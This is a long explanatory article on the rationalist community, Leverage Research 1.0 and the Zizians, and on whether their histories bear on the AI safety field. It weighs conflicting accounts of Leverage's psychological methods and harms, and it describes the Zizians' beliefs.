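# Leverage Research, the Zizians and the case against AI safety

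## What are the rationalist community and the AI safety field?

Leverage Research and the Zizians formed in or near the rationalist community, a loose network centred on the San Francisco Bay Area whose members share an interest in clear thinking and very often worry about artificial intelligence. Leverage Research was a live-in research organisation whose former members describe psychological harm. The Zizians are a small circle around the blogger Ziz LaSota, and reporters have linked them to six violent deaths; they reject the name and deny being a group. Rationalists also helped found AI safety, the research and policy work meant to keep advanced AI from causing serious harm, and critics of that work cite the two groups as evidence against it. In November 2026, Malone News' *The Tech Boys’ New Religions* called the Zizians the "most disturbing example" of a subculture of programmers and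 AI researchers whose beliefs about superintelligent machines have replaced religion. The strength of such evidence depends on how the community, the organisations that came out of it and the present field of AI safety are related.

### A community that began as a readership

The rationalists began as readers of the same blogs. According to *Rational Magic* in The New Atlantis, the first was Overcoming Bias, which the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI researcher, started in 2006 to discuss how people deceive themselves and misjudge evidence. In 2009 Yudkowsky moved to a new site, LessWrong. His essays from those years, known as the Sequences, became the community's founding text. They cover many subjects, and *Rat Traps*, Han's 2024 essay on rationalist writing, mentions a sequence on metaethics, another on quantum physics, and a section titled "How to Actually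 Change Your Mind".

"Rationality" in this setting has two parts, forming true beliefs and acting so as to achieve one's aims. Probability theory supplies the standard for the beliefs. A rationalist tries to hold each belief with a definite degree of confidence and to move that confidence up or down as evidence arrives, by an amount that Bayes' theorem fixes. (Hence the word "Bayesian", which rationalists use constantly and which Han would like them to use less.)

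LessWrong readers argued in the comments, and within a few years several of the best commenters had their own blogs. The best known is Slate Star Codex, which a psychiatrist writing as Scott Alexander started in 2013 and later succeeded with Astral Codex Ten. Other people found the community through *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a fan fiction novel of nearly 700,000 words that Yudkowsky published between 2010 and 2015, in which Harry applies scientific reasoning to the study of magic. The New Atlantis calls the book Yudkowsky's primary medium for recruiting people to the cause of AI risk. In a 2013 survey, a quarter of LessWrong's users said they had found the site through it.

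Some readers then moved in together. The first rationalist group house was Benton House, which aimed to attract talented young rationalists. *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?*, an August 2025 article by Brennan, a member of the community, reports former residents' accounts of learning to drive there, finding a first programming job and playing calibration games, in which players state how sure they are of an answer and then check it. Such shared housing is common in the region's technology industry. In September 2026, The New York Times' *The AI party house where Silicon Valley networking has a dark side* identified at least ten "hacker houses" for start-up founders and AI engineers in general, some charging $10,000 a month for a room. The rationalists' hub today is Lighthaven, a converted hotel in Berkeley owned by Lightcone Infrastructure, which also hosts LessWrong.

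The rationalist community has no formal membership, fee or test of belief. Han read the Sequences and followed the blogs for years, but never went to a meetup or took part on LessWrong. Others take part in everything but call themselves "rationalist-adjacent", or "postrationalist" if they have grown disillusioned. Han considers the yearly survey of Astral Codex Ten readers the closest thing to a census. In 2024, about 35% of respondents called themselves liberal, 30% social democratic and 20% libertarian. These figures suggest that the community is less libertarian than its reputation, but they cover only readers of one blog who chose to answer, and they cannot be used to estimate how many rationalists there are.

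The community's lack of a clear boundary causes two opposite problems. Han points out that, under open membership, the worst fans can end up representing everyone. Gyges (2026), a hostile critic, complains in *AI Safety Is Mostly A Sex Cult In Berkeley, California* that people at the very core escape criticism by calling themselves "adjacent". Both can happen, so anyone arguing about what "the rationalists" did has to specify first which people they mean.

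### How AI came into it

Yudkowsky's fear of AI came before the rationalist community. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, dates its founding to 2000, when Yudkowsky and Brian and Sabine Atkins set it up as the Singularity Institute to accelerate progress towards smarter-than-human AI. Within about three years, Yudkowsky had concluded that such a system would not share human values unless somebody worked out how to make it do so. The institute turned most of its research towards this problem, known as the alignment problem. The blog essays followed from 2006, as part of what MIRI calls Yudkowsky's "field-building efforts".

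The worry about AI is older than LessWrong, and about a decade older than Leverage Research, which was founded in 2011. Neither Leverage Research nor the Zizians helped originate it. But AI was more than one interest among many in the rationalist community. Yudkowsky wrote the Sequences partly to produce people who could think about the problem, and some readers did learn to do so from them.

Anna Salamon, who now heads the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), recalled in late 2025 that about twenty people worked on catastrophic risk from AI in 2008, together doing the work of perhaps five full-time staff. Salamon joined MIRI in 2008. People there kept finding that outsiders dismissed the subject or could not think clearly about it, and in 2011, according to the *Timeline of Center for Applied Rationality*, Salamon volunteered to work out what to do about this. CFAR followed in 2012.

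MIRI and CFAR shared people and a purpose but did quite different work. MIRI studied the AI problem itself, and from 2013 to 2018 it concentrated on mathematical foundations. The Future of Humanity Institute's *FHI Annual Review 2016* (2016) describes one result as resolving a longstanding open problem in game theory. The problem was whether players who each learn by watching the others can all start from beliefs that give at least some probability to the others' actual strategies. By 2020 MIRI's leaders doubted that this sort of research would succeed in time, and from 2023 they shifted much of the institute's effort to public communication. MIRI now argues that governments and companies should stop AI development altogether until someone has solved alignment. Its updates for autumn 2026 include a memo on China's willingness to negotiate over AI.

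Between 2012 and early 2020, CFAR ran about 60 training workshops, each lasting four and a half days and typically bringing together about 25 guests and a dozen staff and volunteers. The workshops cost up to $3,900. Instructors taught techniques such as the "double crux", in which two people who disagree look for the underlying belief that would change both their minds, and trigger-action plans, which tie a new habit to a specific cue. By Salamon's count, roughly 1,900 people attended a programme lasting at least four and a half days.

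CFAR was more of an AI organisation than some observers have recognised. The newsletter Read Max wrote in early 2025 that CFAR "avoids much A.I. talk". *CFAR should explicitly focus on AI safety* (steph, 2016) records that CFAR's official mission was "cause-neutral" until late 2016, when it was revised to focus partly on AI safety. But although the classes may have been about habits and disagreements, Salamon's retrospective says that a large majority of CFAR's donations from 2012 to 2020 came from people worried about AI, who gave because CFAR recruited for MIRI or because they otherwise expected it to help. Salamon also admits to having been frightened about AI "all the time" and to having judged guests largely by whether they might do good safety work, donate or spread the culture. This account is probably a better guide than the official mission, because it is unflattering and the head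 of CFAR published it in a fundraising appeal.

CFAR stopped its workshops in 2020 and resumed them in 2025 with part-time staff. Salamon says the new version no longer aims to recruit for AI safety. *Upcoming CFAR Workshop*, by Davis_Kingsley and pregreene, advertised another workshop for autumn 2026.

### Effective altruism

Effective altruism is the movement outsiders most often confuse with the rationalists, but it is separate. Its adherents try to use evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good. AFP's *Effective Altruism* traces the idea to the philosopher Peter Singer, who argued in 1972 that anyone who would ruin their clothes to save a drowning child should also make sacrifices for strangers far away, since distance makes no moral difference. In 2007 two financial professionals launched GiveWell to measure how much good charities do. Two years later the Oxford philosophers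 William MacAskill and Toby Ord started Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least a tenth of their income. The movement's main causes are global poverty, factory-farmed animals and global catastrophes, including any caused by AI.

AFP attributes much of effective altruism's interest in AI to the rationalists. *Four eras of San Francisco tech culture*, a post on the economics blog Noahpinion, also says that effective altruism took up AI only after the rationalists had established the basic ideas, but it treats effective altruism as largely its own movement. AFP describes the two movements as overlapping heavily in members and ideas. These accounts conflict less than they seem to, since movements with different origins can end up with many of the same people.

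Effective altruist money ties the rationalist community and the AI safety field together more firmly than Noahpinion allows in guessing that effective altruism's influence on the AI debate is smaller than people think. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), the effective altruist funder through which the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz gives, had granted MIRI over $14.7 million by July 2022, according to EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. Effective altruists also bought a good share of CFAR's workshop places. Yáñez-Richards (2026) reported for the news agency EFE, in *Qué es el altruismo eficaz, su nexo con la IA*, that donors from the movement helped finance the founding of Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, denies being an effective altruist. His brother-in-law and former roommate, Holden Karnofsky, co-founded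 GiveWell.

### Three circles

Three circles need to be distinguished. They are easy to treat as one group because they share so many friends and funders.

The *rationalist community* is the readership and the social scene around it. It has no officers who could admit or expel people, or apologise for them.

The *organisations that rationalists founded*, chiefly MIRI, CFAR and Lightcone Infrastructure, have staff, budgets and leaders who can turn people away from events and be held responsible for what happens at them. Leverage Research was independent of these organisations, although it hired heavily from the rationalist and effective altruist communities.

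The *AI safety field of 2026* is everyone who works on keeping advanced AI from doing serious harm, whether in companies, universities, governments or Berkeley non-profits. As early as 2016, the Future of Humanity Institute, then a research centre at Oxford, reported that its associate Jan Leike had written one paper with two MIRI researchers and another with colleagues at Google DeepMind, the University of Alberta and the Australian National University. The research organisation FAR.AI lists among its *Past Events* alignment workshops in San Diego in December 2025, just before one of the main machine-learning conferences, and in London in March 2026. Worry about AI has spread beyond the field. In a poll that TheZvi cited in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther* in autumn 2026, 64% of American voters thought it at least somewhat likely that AI could threaten humanity's survival.

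Not everyone who campaigns on AI risk follows Yudkowsky, and some dislike being associated with him. Holly Elmore runs PauseAI US, which organises protests for a halt to AI development. In *Holly Elmore Picks a FIGHT With Eliezer Yudkowsky!?*, an October 2026 interview with Liron Shapira, she accused Yudkowsky of damaging the cause's reputation and making it harder to do AI safety work in public.

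Still, the circles overlap a good deal. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* estimates that between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, mostly men and nearly all white, attended a San Francisco protest in March 2026, and argues that the movement needs a broader base. Transformer's *Plz Don’t Kill Us* recounts the movement's next attempt to build one, which began in July at Lighthaven, the rationalists' gathering place. Nearly 60 video creators moved in for a month-long bootcamp, partly funded by MIRI, that was meant to liven up the publicity for AI safety. Each had to post a short video every day, on AI or almost anything else.

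Critics tend to conflate these circles. *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) revealed in September 2026 that a political adviser to President Trump had written a memo asserting that effective altruism "built the AI-doom pipeline". Noahpinion replied that the White House had the wrong group and was really after the rationalists. Talking Points Memo's *We Need to Talk about AI, the ‘Rationalists’ and ‘Longtermism’* groups effective altruism, rationalism and longtermism (the view that the far future should weigh heavily in present choices) under a single label, "ERL".

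Gyges deliberately goes furthest, claiming that everyone in AI safety outside Yudkowsky's core group is, in effect, a smokescreen for it. As evidence, Gyges notes that Yudkowsky introduced the founders of DeepMind to the investor Peter Thiel, who helped fund it, and that Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky had been "critical in the decision to start openai". This shows that Yudkowsky played a part in the origins of both companies, but not that a safety researcher at either one today belongs to his circle or takes direction from it. The companies are evidently not taking direction on the main point, since Yudkowsky wants them to stop building these systems.

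### "Cult" and guilt by association

Many people who write about Leverage Research and the Zizians call them cults, but the word lumps together very different kinds of groups. Spencer Greenberg, who hosts the podcast Clearer Thinking, guesses that people associate five to ten traits with cults, call a group "cult-y" when it shows three or four, and then forget how it differs from a group with all of them. One such trait is a shared set of unusual beliefs, which the rationalist community has by any account.

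"High-demand group" is a plainer term than "cult". It means a group that takes over much of its members' time, relationships and judgement, and it leaves open whether the group hurt anyone. Brennan applies it even to Benton House, where one resident, Mike Blume, used to get out of bed believing that the future of the universe depended on it. Blume had arrived depressed and unemployed, learned to program, and remembers the period as a big improvement. The term can describe both Benton House and Leverage Research without assuming they were the same sort of place, so "cult" is best left to quotations and reports of what other people say.

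Guilt by association means rejecting a claim or a person because of a link to someone discredited, when that link is irrelevant to whether the claim is true or the person is at fault. Pointing out the link is a fair objection when it is relevant, such as when a claim rests on the discredited person's testimony.

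## What happened at Leverage Research?

Geoff Anders, the founder of Leverage Research, says that as a teenager he planned the course of his life. He would get as far as he could in philosophy, then in individual psychology, and then use that to understand groups and societies. He would then know how to improve the world. His diagram of the plan has about ten boxes, from "Answer all philosophical questions" to "Improve the world as much as possible". He took a doctorate in philosophy at Rutgers University and started Leverage in 2011. "Leverage 1.0" is now the common name for the organisation from 2011 to 2019 and the companies that grew out of it. Anders still runs a much smaller Leverage Research, whose employees do not live together.

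The most detailed history is Lydia Laurenson's *The Inside Story Of Leverage Research 1.0* (2026), which professional magazine fact-checkers reviewed before publication. Laurenson got Anders and several former members to talk on the record, but is not a detached observer. James Dama, one of the main sources, is a close friend, and Laurenson has had spiritual experiences and so finds talk of demons less strange than most reporters would.

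### Money, housing and a conference

Anders found his first big donor at a Singularity Summit, part of a conference series that Yudkowsky and Peter Thiel had helped to start. In a New York hotel room, he told Jaan Tallinn, a software billionaire, that the world's worst problems persisted mainly because of a lack of insight into human behaviour, rather than a lack of money or technology. He showed Tallinn a spreadsheet recording working weeks of over a hundred hours. Tallinn gave $100,000, and Thiel followed with several hundred thousand more.

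Leverage started in a New York brownstone and soon moved to a large house in Oakland, where it hosted a conference for effective altruists in 2013. Laurenson calls this the first EA Global. Larissa Hesketh-Rowe, who ran the Centre for Effective Altruism in 2018 and joined Leverage the year after, calls it the EA Summit and says Leverage held another in 2014 before handing the conferences over to the Centre. Thiel and Holden Karnofsky both appear in the promotional video.

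The group outgrew the house in about a year and took over a four-storey apartment building by Lake Merritt, which members called 454 after the street number. They sang sea shanties, put on plays and went to Denny's at two in the morning. Researchers chose their own subjects, and one compared the freedom to academic tenure. Members ranged politically from feminists to neoreactionaries, who belonged to an online right-wing subculture. Emily Crotteau, who joined in 2015 instead of starting a doctorate in biology, remembers the early period as "very, very idyllic".

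Investors expected something in return, but a charity doing open-ended research had little to give them. In 2015 Leverage set up a company, Paradigm Academy, to train exceptional people in exchange for a share of their later income. In 2017 Anders promised Thiel that within three years he would find ten "masters" of some discipline, or create them using Leverage's psychological methods.

### From charting to bodywork

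Nearly all members, whatever their project, spent hours examining their own minds. They did this through "debugging," long guided conversations meant to find and change a person's hidden beliefs or motives. Nevin Freeman, the fifth employee, says they hoped to learn what made a few people, such as Elon Musk, so much more capable than everyone else.

The theory behind it was Connection Theory, which Anders first drafted as a graduate student. It holds that people have a few basic goals and act on their beliefs about how to reach them. Anders's *Summary of Leverage Introspection Research* (2024) sets out a revised version in six rules. The three most important are that people always believe they will achieve their basic goals, that they act according to what they believe will happen, and that their beliefs adjust to explain what they sense, but only locally and only where they are paying attention.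 A false belief can therefore last for years if the person never pays attention to it. If this is right, a fear or a bad habit rests on a belief, and anyone who finds that belief and supplies the right information can change the behaviour.

Leverage's researchers used charting to map a person's goals and beliefs. The researcher asked "What is an action you take?" and then "What is good about that?", repeating the second question until the person named something they wanted for its own sake. The answers were recorded in a diagram of boxes and arrows. The researcher also asked questions such as "Do you have the ability to do that?" to find out what the person felt powerless to do, because Leverage's researchers thought that people plan around what they believe they can't do. The researcher then tried to overturn one of these beliefs and watched whether the person's other beliefs, and eventually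 their conduct, changed as the chart predicted. Charts had between 150 and 950 boxes and took about 40 hours each to make at first, though later ones took only a few.

Freeman used charting on his own social anxiety. He had always felt uncomfortable walking past people in the street, and a colleague helped him trace this to beliefs about how society marks some people as creepy. They talked until he thought his beliefs had changed. He felt waves of tingling and relaxation, and afterwards he was noticeably less anxious in public.

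People often state what they think they ought to believe, so Leverage added a technique called belief reporting. The person resolved to tell the truth and then said a sentence aloud, often followed by its opposite. If the words came smoothly and seemed to resonate, the researcher concluded that the person really believed them. Hesitation, shrugging or a feeling of resistance suggested that they didn't. Researchers usually repeated the test after trying to change a belief, to see whether it had changed.

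Most of these checks depended on one another. Researchers built charts from what people reported about themselves, and a changed report was their quickest evidence that a chart was right. Anders concedes that an investigator could sometimes change someone's belief report just by changing the investigator's own intention, which is a serious flaw in using those reports as measurements. He also predicts that later researchers will find apparent counterexamples that brief examination will show not to be real ones, an expectation that leaves the theory little chance of failing.

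Anders had an argument for doing without controlled trials. Tyler Alterman, who had worked in psychology laboratories and lost faith in the field, recalls Anders asking him to imagine taking a pill and floating off the ground for five minutes, then taking another and floating again. Alterman probably wouldn't need an experiment to believe the pill worked, because people never float otherwise. But Leverage was treating problems like anxiety and pain, which come and go by themselves and respond to attention and expectation. One researcher, who had suffered from cluster headaches since she was seven, says they have been much better in the eight years since a charting session in 2016. The session may well have helped her, but one such case cannot show that it did.

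From about 2016, researchers encountered what felt like blocked-off areas of the mind, where they could not keep their attention. Bodywork seemed to help them reach these areas. A funder interested in energy healing had introduced them to a healer in 2015, and several members took her two-year course at about $10,000 each. In 2017 the same funder sent a second practitioner, whom Laurenson calls David, and Leverage made him a visiting lecturer. According to one former member, David said he could heal or cause cancer with a touch.

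In a typical session, the practitioner laid a hand on the subject and described whatever images or feelings came up. Crotteau, whom colleagues considered unusually gifted, would touch and "read" somebody while another researcher charted them. Later, some researchers tried to read people from several feet away. Freeman asked them to start with an easier test, saying whether there was anyone behind a wall. They brought him examples, but he could always think of an ordinary way they might have got the information.

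### James Dama and the Intention War

Dama came to Leverage from physics, with a doctorate from the University of Chicago and a fellowship at Columbia. He had seen burnout, suicides and allegations of fraud in academic science, and hoped to turn his research into a business through Leverage's new start-up incubator. During his recruitment, a bodyworker touched him very lightly. Dama normally needed two or three cups of coffee a day, but found afterwards that even a little caffeine made him jittery. His recruiter also gave him the standard warning, which listed twitching, shaking, severe depression, paranoia, nightmares and sexual arousal as apparent side effects of Leverage's methods.

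Dama moved into 454 in 2017. He sometimes heard screams and hysterical crying through the walls, and colleagues assured him that this was normal for the psychology programme. The incubator soon fell apart, and he joined the psychology programme instead. He thought the move would be temporary, but he became good enough at charting to co-write the manual.

In mid-2018 Dama's girlfriend, who was also his superior in the programme, was spasming and screaming, and a colleague came to fetch him. After helping her, he began to have nightmares, pains and catatonic episodes again for the first time in years. Bodywork gave some relief. Introspection brought up fragments of what might have been memories of sexual abuse in early childhood. He knew that memories recovered this way are unreliable, but kept looking. He started having panic attacks, grew afraid to drive, sent his former doctoral adviser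 an email he now calls unhinged, and broke off his main relationship.

By then Crotteau had tried to slow the work down. On 4 July 2018 she called a meeting about the safety of bodywork and brought a list of ill effects, including bad headaches, fever, nausea and fear. Her colleagues added panic attacks, paralysis, ringing in the ears and rashes. Crotteau says Anders rebuked her soon afterwards for making people less willing to experiment. Anders says he believed she and her friends, including Dama, were trying to monopolise bodywork. Laurenson suspects money was also a factor, since bodywork impressed funders quickly and Anders still had to keep his promise to Thiel.

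Members had also begun to talk about "intention objects", meaning things they perceived in the mind's eye that sometimes seemed to have a will of their own. Some members called them demons, while others disliked the word or doubted the objects existed. But some people in at least two subgroups came to think the objects were contagious, and this led to the months of paranoia in late 2018 that members call the Intention War. Tee Barnett, who was recruited that year, remembers colleagues telling him that he was passing objects to them without meaning to, "sort of like a germ". They held group meditations of ten to fifteen minutes to cleanse themselves, which he found helpful. When they then asked him to stop seeing a good friend, he refused and left the subgroup.

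An accusation of this kind is very hard to answer. Barnett's colleagues said they could sense that he had picked up an object whether or not he could sense it himself, so he couldn't refute them by saying he sensed nothing. Leverage's methods had probably prepared people to accept such claims, by training them to treat vivid inner images as information about other minds. Members of the group had also been rivals over status and lovers for years.

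Dama, who had experience modelling diseases, approached the problem as an epidemic. In his model, a mind copies something it has absorbed from another person, much as a host copies a virus. In late 2018 he brought together representatives of all the major subgroups to share evidence and agree on terms. They decided that each contagion exploited a particular emotional weakness, and that people could gain a sort of immunity by working on the weakness first. This gave the factions a way to talk to each other, but it also gave everyone a reason to keep searching themselves and their friends for weaknesses, and some did so for years. Dama still has panic attacks so severe that he cannot drive and has trouble working. He and Crotteau married in 2024, and neither feels fully recovered.

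On 30 June 2019 Anders called everyone to the room where Leverage displayed photographs of its members, grouped by team. He told them that the project "had ceased to fulfill its function" and cried as he began taking the photographs down. He traces the decision to a conversation with a leader of the psychology programme, who had seemed worn down and miserable. Hesketh-Rowe gave a much drier account later that year, saying that the teams had grown apart and that many researchers who had joined for the freedom did not want central management. That account does not mention bodywork or the Intention War. Leverage acknowledged in a 2022 paper that this line of research had harmed some people psychologically and had added to the tension before the break-up.

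### Conflicting accounts

Outsiders had heard rumours of séances and demons since 2018, but the detailed accounts came out in autumn 2021, when Anders was raising money for the new Leverage. In September an anonymous LessWrong user, BayAreaHuman, posted *Common knowledge about Leverage Research 1.0*, a list of claims about how the organisation had worked, gathered from friends inside it. A former employee, prevlev anon, replied in October that several of the claims were false.

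| Subject | *Common knowledge about Leverage Research 1.0* | prevlev anon |
|---|---|---|
| Housing | Perhaps half of the members lived in Leverage's building, and new ones got particular encouragement to do so | Lived there at first for convenience, soon moved out, and nobody seemed to mind |
| Debugging | Leverage expected paid members to have sessions with a trainer who also judged their work | Sessions were voluntary, members chose their trainers, and trainers did not assess performance |
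| Secrecy | Members signed an agreement not to publish almost anything, and one got a stern reprimand for starting a personal blog | The policy was looser than those of ordinary companies and allowed personal blogs |
| Purpose | To take over American or global government and so coordinate humanity | To improve the world through social science |
| Anders | Many members thought him one of the best theorists in the world | Neither believed this nor felt any pressure to |

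Both writers may be accurately describing what they saw or heard. Leverage was a set of loosely connected teams, and people's experiences depended on which team they joined and when. prevlev anon mentions two smaller groups whose members apparently did have to train one another, and knows of at least two former employees who had seriously bad experiences. BayAreaHuman's account of the organisation's purpose has some support. In the LessWrong discussion *Zoe Curzi’s Experience with Leverage Research*, someone who had spent a couple of months at Leverage in 2014 recalled a plan to turn members into figures like Elon Musk and take over the world. prevlev anon joined after the original mission had changed and knew of it only by hearsay.

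The essay discussed there did more than any other to change Leverage's reputation. Zoe Curzi, a former researcher, published it under her own name on 13 October 2021. She described many months of near-constant terror that others would invade her mind. On most nights she prayed for hours to get rid of "demons" she felt she had picked up from colleagues, and she reported symptoms of post-traumatic stress. An unsigned first-person account, *Post-Leverage Effects in More Detail*, tells a very similar story about the time after leaving. Its author woke at night in tears or with a throat closed by panic, spent hours typing at a laptop to "debug" supposed demons, and was exhausted for at least six months. Therapy helped little in the first year, partly because the author had come to believe that anyone working without Leverage's tools was a hack.

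Several of Curzi's former colleagues told Laurenson they were glad Curzi had spoken out but thought she had described other people inaccurately. They admitted using the word "séance" but disputed her account of what it referred to. One member of her working group said many of the details she gave were the opposite of what had happened.

Accounts conflict most sharply over psychosis. Curzi wrote that she believed at least one person had suffered "a full-on psychic break", which Laurenson takes to mean a psychotic break. Laurenson contacted the person Curzi most probably had in mind, who denies it and says that strange ways of talking were normal in the psychology programme then. The person's boss remembers them seeming fine and doing their job as usual. Nobody claims that a professional ever diagnosed a psychotic break in a member, and Laurenson found little evidence that one occurred.

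This is the right reading, though the evidence is thin. The lack of a diagnosis means little in a group where many people distrusted academic psychology and some distrusted therapists. Colleagues can also miss psychosis. A commenter on BayAreaHuman's post once realised that an acquaintance was psychotic, partly because he said that God was talking to him through his cereal box. A mutual friend had taken this for a metaphor. A delusion would have been even harder to notice in a building where people discussed demons in earnest. Curzi's claim is therefore possible but unproven, though her own terror and the lasting panic that Dama reports do not depend on it.

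In December 2021 Cathleen, who had run Leverage's operations, published a long account defending the project. She argued that anyone who seriously tries to understand the mind is likely to discover very strange things. She thought the group had made important discoveries, although outsiders have yet to see research that supports this. But she also wrote that the final conflict and the break-up had been very bad for some members, who had relied on Leverage for their friends, income and romantic prospects.

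Anders then held an internal inquiry and published its findings in 2022. The report attributed many of the bad experiences to the difficulties of "a complex, emotionally intense, and unusual project" and of psychological self-improvement in general. Crotteau and Dama had taken part hoping for some accountability, and they now say the inquiry whitewashed Leverage 1.0. The inquiry could not settle much, because Anders ran it though his own decisions were in question, and because not everyone agreed to talk to the investigators. The report conceded that the people with the worst experiences might be among those who declined.

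Some former members remain grateful. prevlev anon calls Leverage the best intellectual environment of their life and says one training session lastingly reduced their social anxiety. Freeman believes his colleagues were investigating something real, and he still runs Reserve, the cryptocurrency company that members founded hoping to fund everything else. prevlev anon complains that rationalists tend to dismiss people who say such things as "still brainwashed". The complaint is fair, because anyone who dismisses favorable accounts this way will never find out if the gossip is wrong.

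### Control over members

Secrecy was part of life at Leverage from early on. During the first training course for new staff, in 2015, Anders told established members to hide certain information from the trainees, who lived in the same building, and told the trainees to try to find it out. Later, a researcher copying files from a Leverage server for her work set off an alarm that made her look like a hacker. The quarrel that followed helped drive her and David out.

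When the organisation broke up, Leverage asked members to sign an agreement about what they would disclose. Curzi wrote that Anders had pressed her to sign at least three times, saying each time that everyone else had. Leverage said in an October 2021 email to former members that just over half had signed. If Curzi remembers these conversations correctly, what Anders told her was untrue.

According to Laurenson, many members lived in buildings that Leverage's leaders controlled, and those from abroad had visas that depended on their jobs, so losing a job there could also mean losing a home or a visa. Laurenson does not describe any leader threatening to use this against someone, but it made leaving or complaining riskier, which is one reason the rebuke to Crotteau matters. She considered quitting after the safety meeting, but stayed because she expected things to get worse and did not want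 to abandon her colleagues.

Anders also had relationships with people who worked for him. In April 2018 one of them discovered that he had secretly started a romance with another colleague he practised bodywork with. He told Laurenson, with tears in his eyes, that this was the worst thing he had done. Many members believed that his romantic choices affected which projects got resources. BayAreaHuman knew of three relationships over ten years, saw no reason to think any of them were non-consensual, and almost regretted mentioning them. prevlev anon adds that one of the women was already Anders's partner when she applied, and that the hiring committee knew this.

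"High-demand group" describes Leverage 1.0 better than "ordinary employer with odd habits" does, at least for those who lived in the building and worked in the psychology programme, but it describes prevlev anon's experience poorly. Members were aware of the danger of becoming a cult, and Crotteau recalls that they repeatedly watched a video called "How to Start a Cult" to avoid it.

### Leverage and AI

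Leverage did very little AI work of any kind, though critics cite it against AI safety. Laurenson reports that most members ruled the subject out early because they concluded nobody could pursue it safely. Recruits still heard AI mentioned, along with ageing and factory farming, as something they might work on, and the 2015 trainees read a summary of what to take seriously in the field. Hesketh-Rowe names poverty, totalitarianism and nuclear war as the problems that troubled the founders. In his 2024 summary of the introspection research, Anders mentions AI only in passing, in a sketch of the history of cognitive science.

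Curzi's essay mentions an "Alignment Group". The name alone is no evidence that the group worked on AI, because people use "alignment" for agreement within an organisation as well as for the alignment problem in AI.

Leverage was connected to AI safety through people and money. Freeman found LessWrong through an article on an environmental website, became a visiting fellow at MIRI, and gave half his salary to people working on AI. After meeting Anders, he gave the money to Anders instead, so in this case at least, Leverage drew funds away from AI safety. Anders says the building's many visitors included the activist Aaron Swartz, the anti-ageing entrepreneur Bryan Johnson, and Dario Amodei, who had not yet co-founded Anthropic.

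Leverage developed alongside the rationalist community, not as an offshoot of it. Anders arrived with his own theory and his own plan, and recruited among rationalists and effective altruists because he found ambitious young people there who distrusted established institutions. Crotteau had discovered the rationalists through Yudkowsky's Harry Potter novel, and several effective altruist organisations tried to hire her before she chose Leverage. Hesketh-Rowe says Leverage relied less on Bayesian reasoning and numerical models than effective altruists do, and focused much more on individual psychology and power.

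LessWrong's readers were sceptical of Connection Theory from the start. In 2012 Yudkowsky asked Anders what it predicted that mainstream cognitive science did not. Anders answered, roughly, that it made no new general predictions but allowed good specific ones about a person once you had mapped their beliefs in detail. Relations later grew worse. The visitor from 2014 later rated Leverage about nine out of ten for how far it could distort its members' sense of reality, and rated none of the others, including MIRI and CFAR, above seven. This was one person's impression from a short stay. The worst part of working at Leverage for prevlev anon was the hostility of rationalists and effective altruists, some of whom sent hate mail.

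## Who are the Zizians, and what are they accused of?

Ziz LaSota moved to the Bay Area in 2016 because she wanted to work on the risk from AI. Most members of Leverage Research had ruled that subject out, so LaSota's case touches AI safety more directly than theirs does. She was about 25, with a degree in computer engineering from the University of Alaska Fairbanks. She had also been an intern at NASA and had dropped out of a master's course in Illinois. She read LessWrong and Yudkowsky's Harry Potter novel avidly, and hoped to find a place among the rationalists and effective altruists. (The name Ziz comes from a character in *Worm*, an online serial novel.)

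### CFAR, the boats and the blog

LaSota attended CFAR's events as a guest. Anna Salamon tried to keep her out of a fellowship because of her strange beliefs and behaviour at earlier events, but a committee overruled Salamon. CFAR stopped inviting LaSota after more staff raised concerns.

Salamon's judgement looks good in hindsight. The committee knew much less than readers do today, and many harmless people also have odd theories and odd manners. CFAR could bar LaSota from its own events but could not control whom she met elsewhere. One CFAR employee later described the people LaSota tried to recruit as clever, isolated and extremely vulnerable trans women, most of them somewhat autistic.

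Rents in the Bay Area were high, and LaSota and several fellow effective altruists decided to live on the water. They started with sailboats in the Berkeley Marina. In 2017 LaSota began recruiting for what she called the Rationalist Fleet. The group bought a Second World War-era tugboat, renamed it *Caleb* and sailed it from Alaska to Pillar Point Harbor, south of San Francisco. They struggled to maintain it and eventually abandoned it. Some of them moved into trailers and converted box trucks. Curtis Lind, an elderly man who kept a boat in the same harbour, offered them space on a lot he owned in Vallejo, north-east of San Francisco.

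During these years LaSota also wrote a blog about her theories of the mind and her complaints about the rationalist organisations. She often wore a black cape and said her religion was Sith, after the villains of *Star Wars*.

### Veganism and divided brains

LaSota and her friends have no agreed set of beliefs. Most of what outsiders know about their ideas comes from her blog and from former acquaintances, and a given defendant may not believe what the blog says.

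Some of them have called themselves "vegan anarchotranshumanists". They regard eating meat as a grave wrong, reject the authority of the state, and want technology to take minds beyond their biological limits. Their veganism also shapes their fear of AI. If animals matter morally as people do, an AI that serves only human wishes could be a disaster for most of the beings that matter. LaSota and her associates accused MIRI and CFAR of ignoring this.

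LaSota also held that the two hemispheres of a brain can be two people, each with its own gender and interests, and that either may be good or evil. Patients whose hemispheres were surgically disconnected to treat epilepsy have shown some odd divisions of awareness. But in an ordinary brain the two sides communicate constantly, and nothing in the research on these patients suggests that the hemispheres have separate genders or moral characters.

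Two practices accompanied the theory. "Debucketing" was meant to free people from social constraints so that they would act on their moral ideals. "Unihemispheric sleep" was meant to let one half of the brain sleep while the other stayed awake, as happens in dolphins. In humans, this amounts to a form of sleep deprivation. Those who tried it hoped to "jailbreak" the mind and strengthen their commitment to the cause.

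Maia Pasek, a trans woman from Poland who had taken up these ideas, died by suicide in March 2018. An anonymous rationalist blamed an attempt at unihemispheric sleep. LaSota replied on her blog that Pasek had not done it correctly, yet in a discussion with Salamon she cited the same death as proof that the technique worked. Someone who reasons like this can never discover that a technique is dangerous. Outsiders can't determine whether the technique caused Pasek's death. Prolonged sleep loss can make a mental illness worse, but suicides seldom have a single cause.

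Most people in the circle were transgender or non-binary, and LaSota wrote that trans women had minds uniquely suited to AI safety research. She and her associates accused MIRI and CFAR of discriminating against trans women. Their most serious accusation was that donors' money had been used to pay off a former staff member who had accused MIRI leaders of statutory rape and a cover-up. They considered giving in to blackmail a serious wrong in itself, partly because of how they interpreted timeless decision theory, Yudkowsky's theory of rational choice. The accusations come from people in a bitter quarrel with both organisations, and no court has upheld them.

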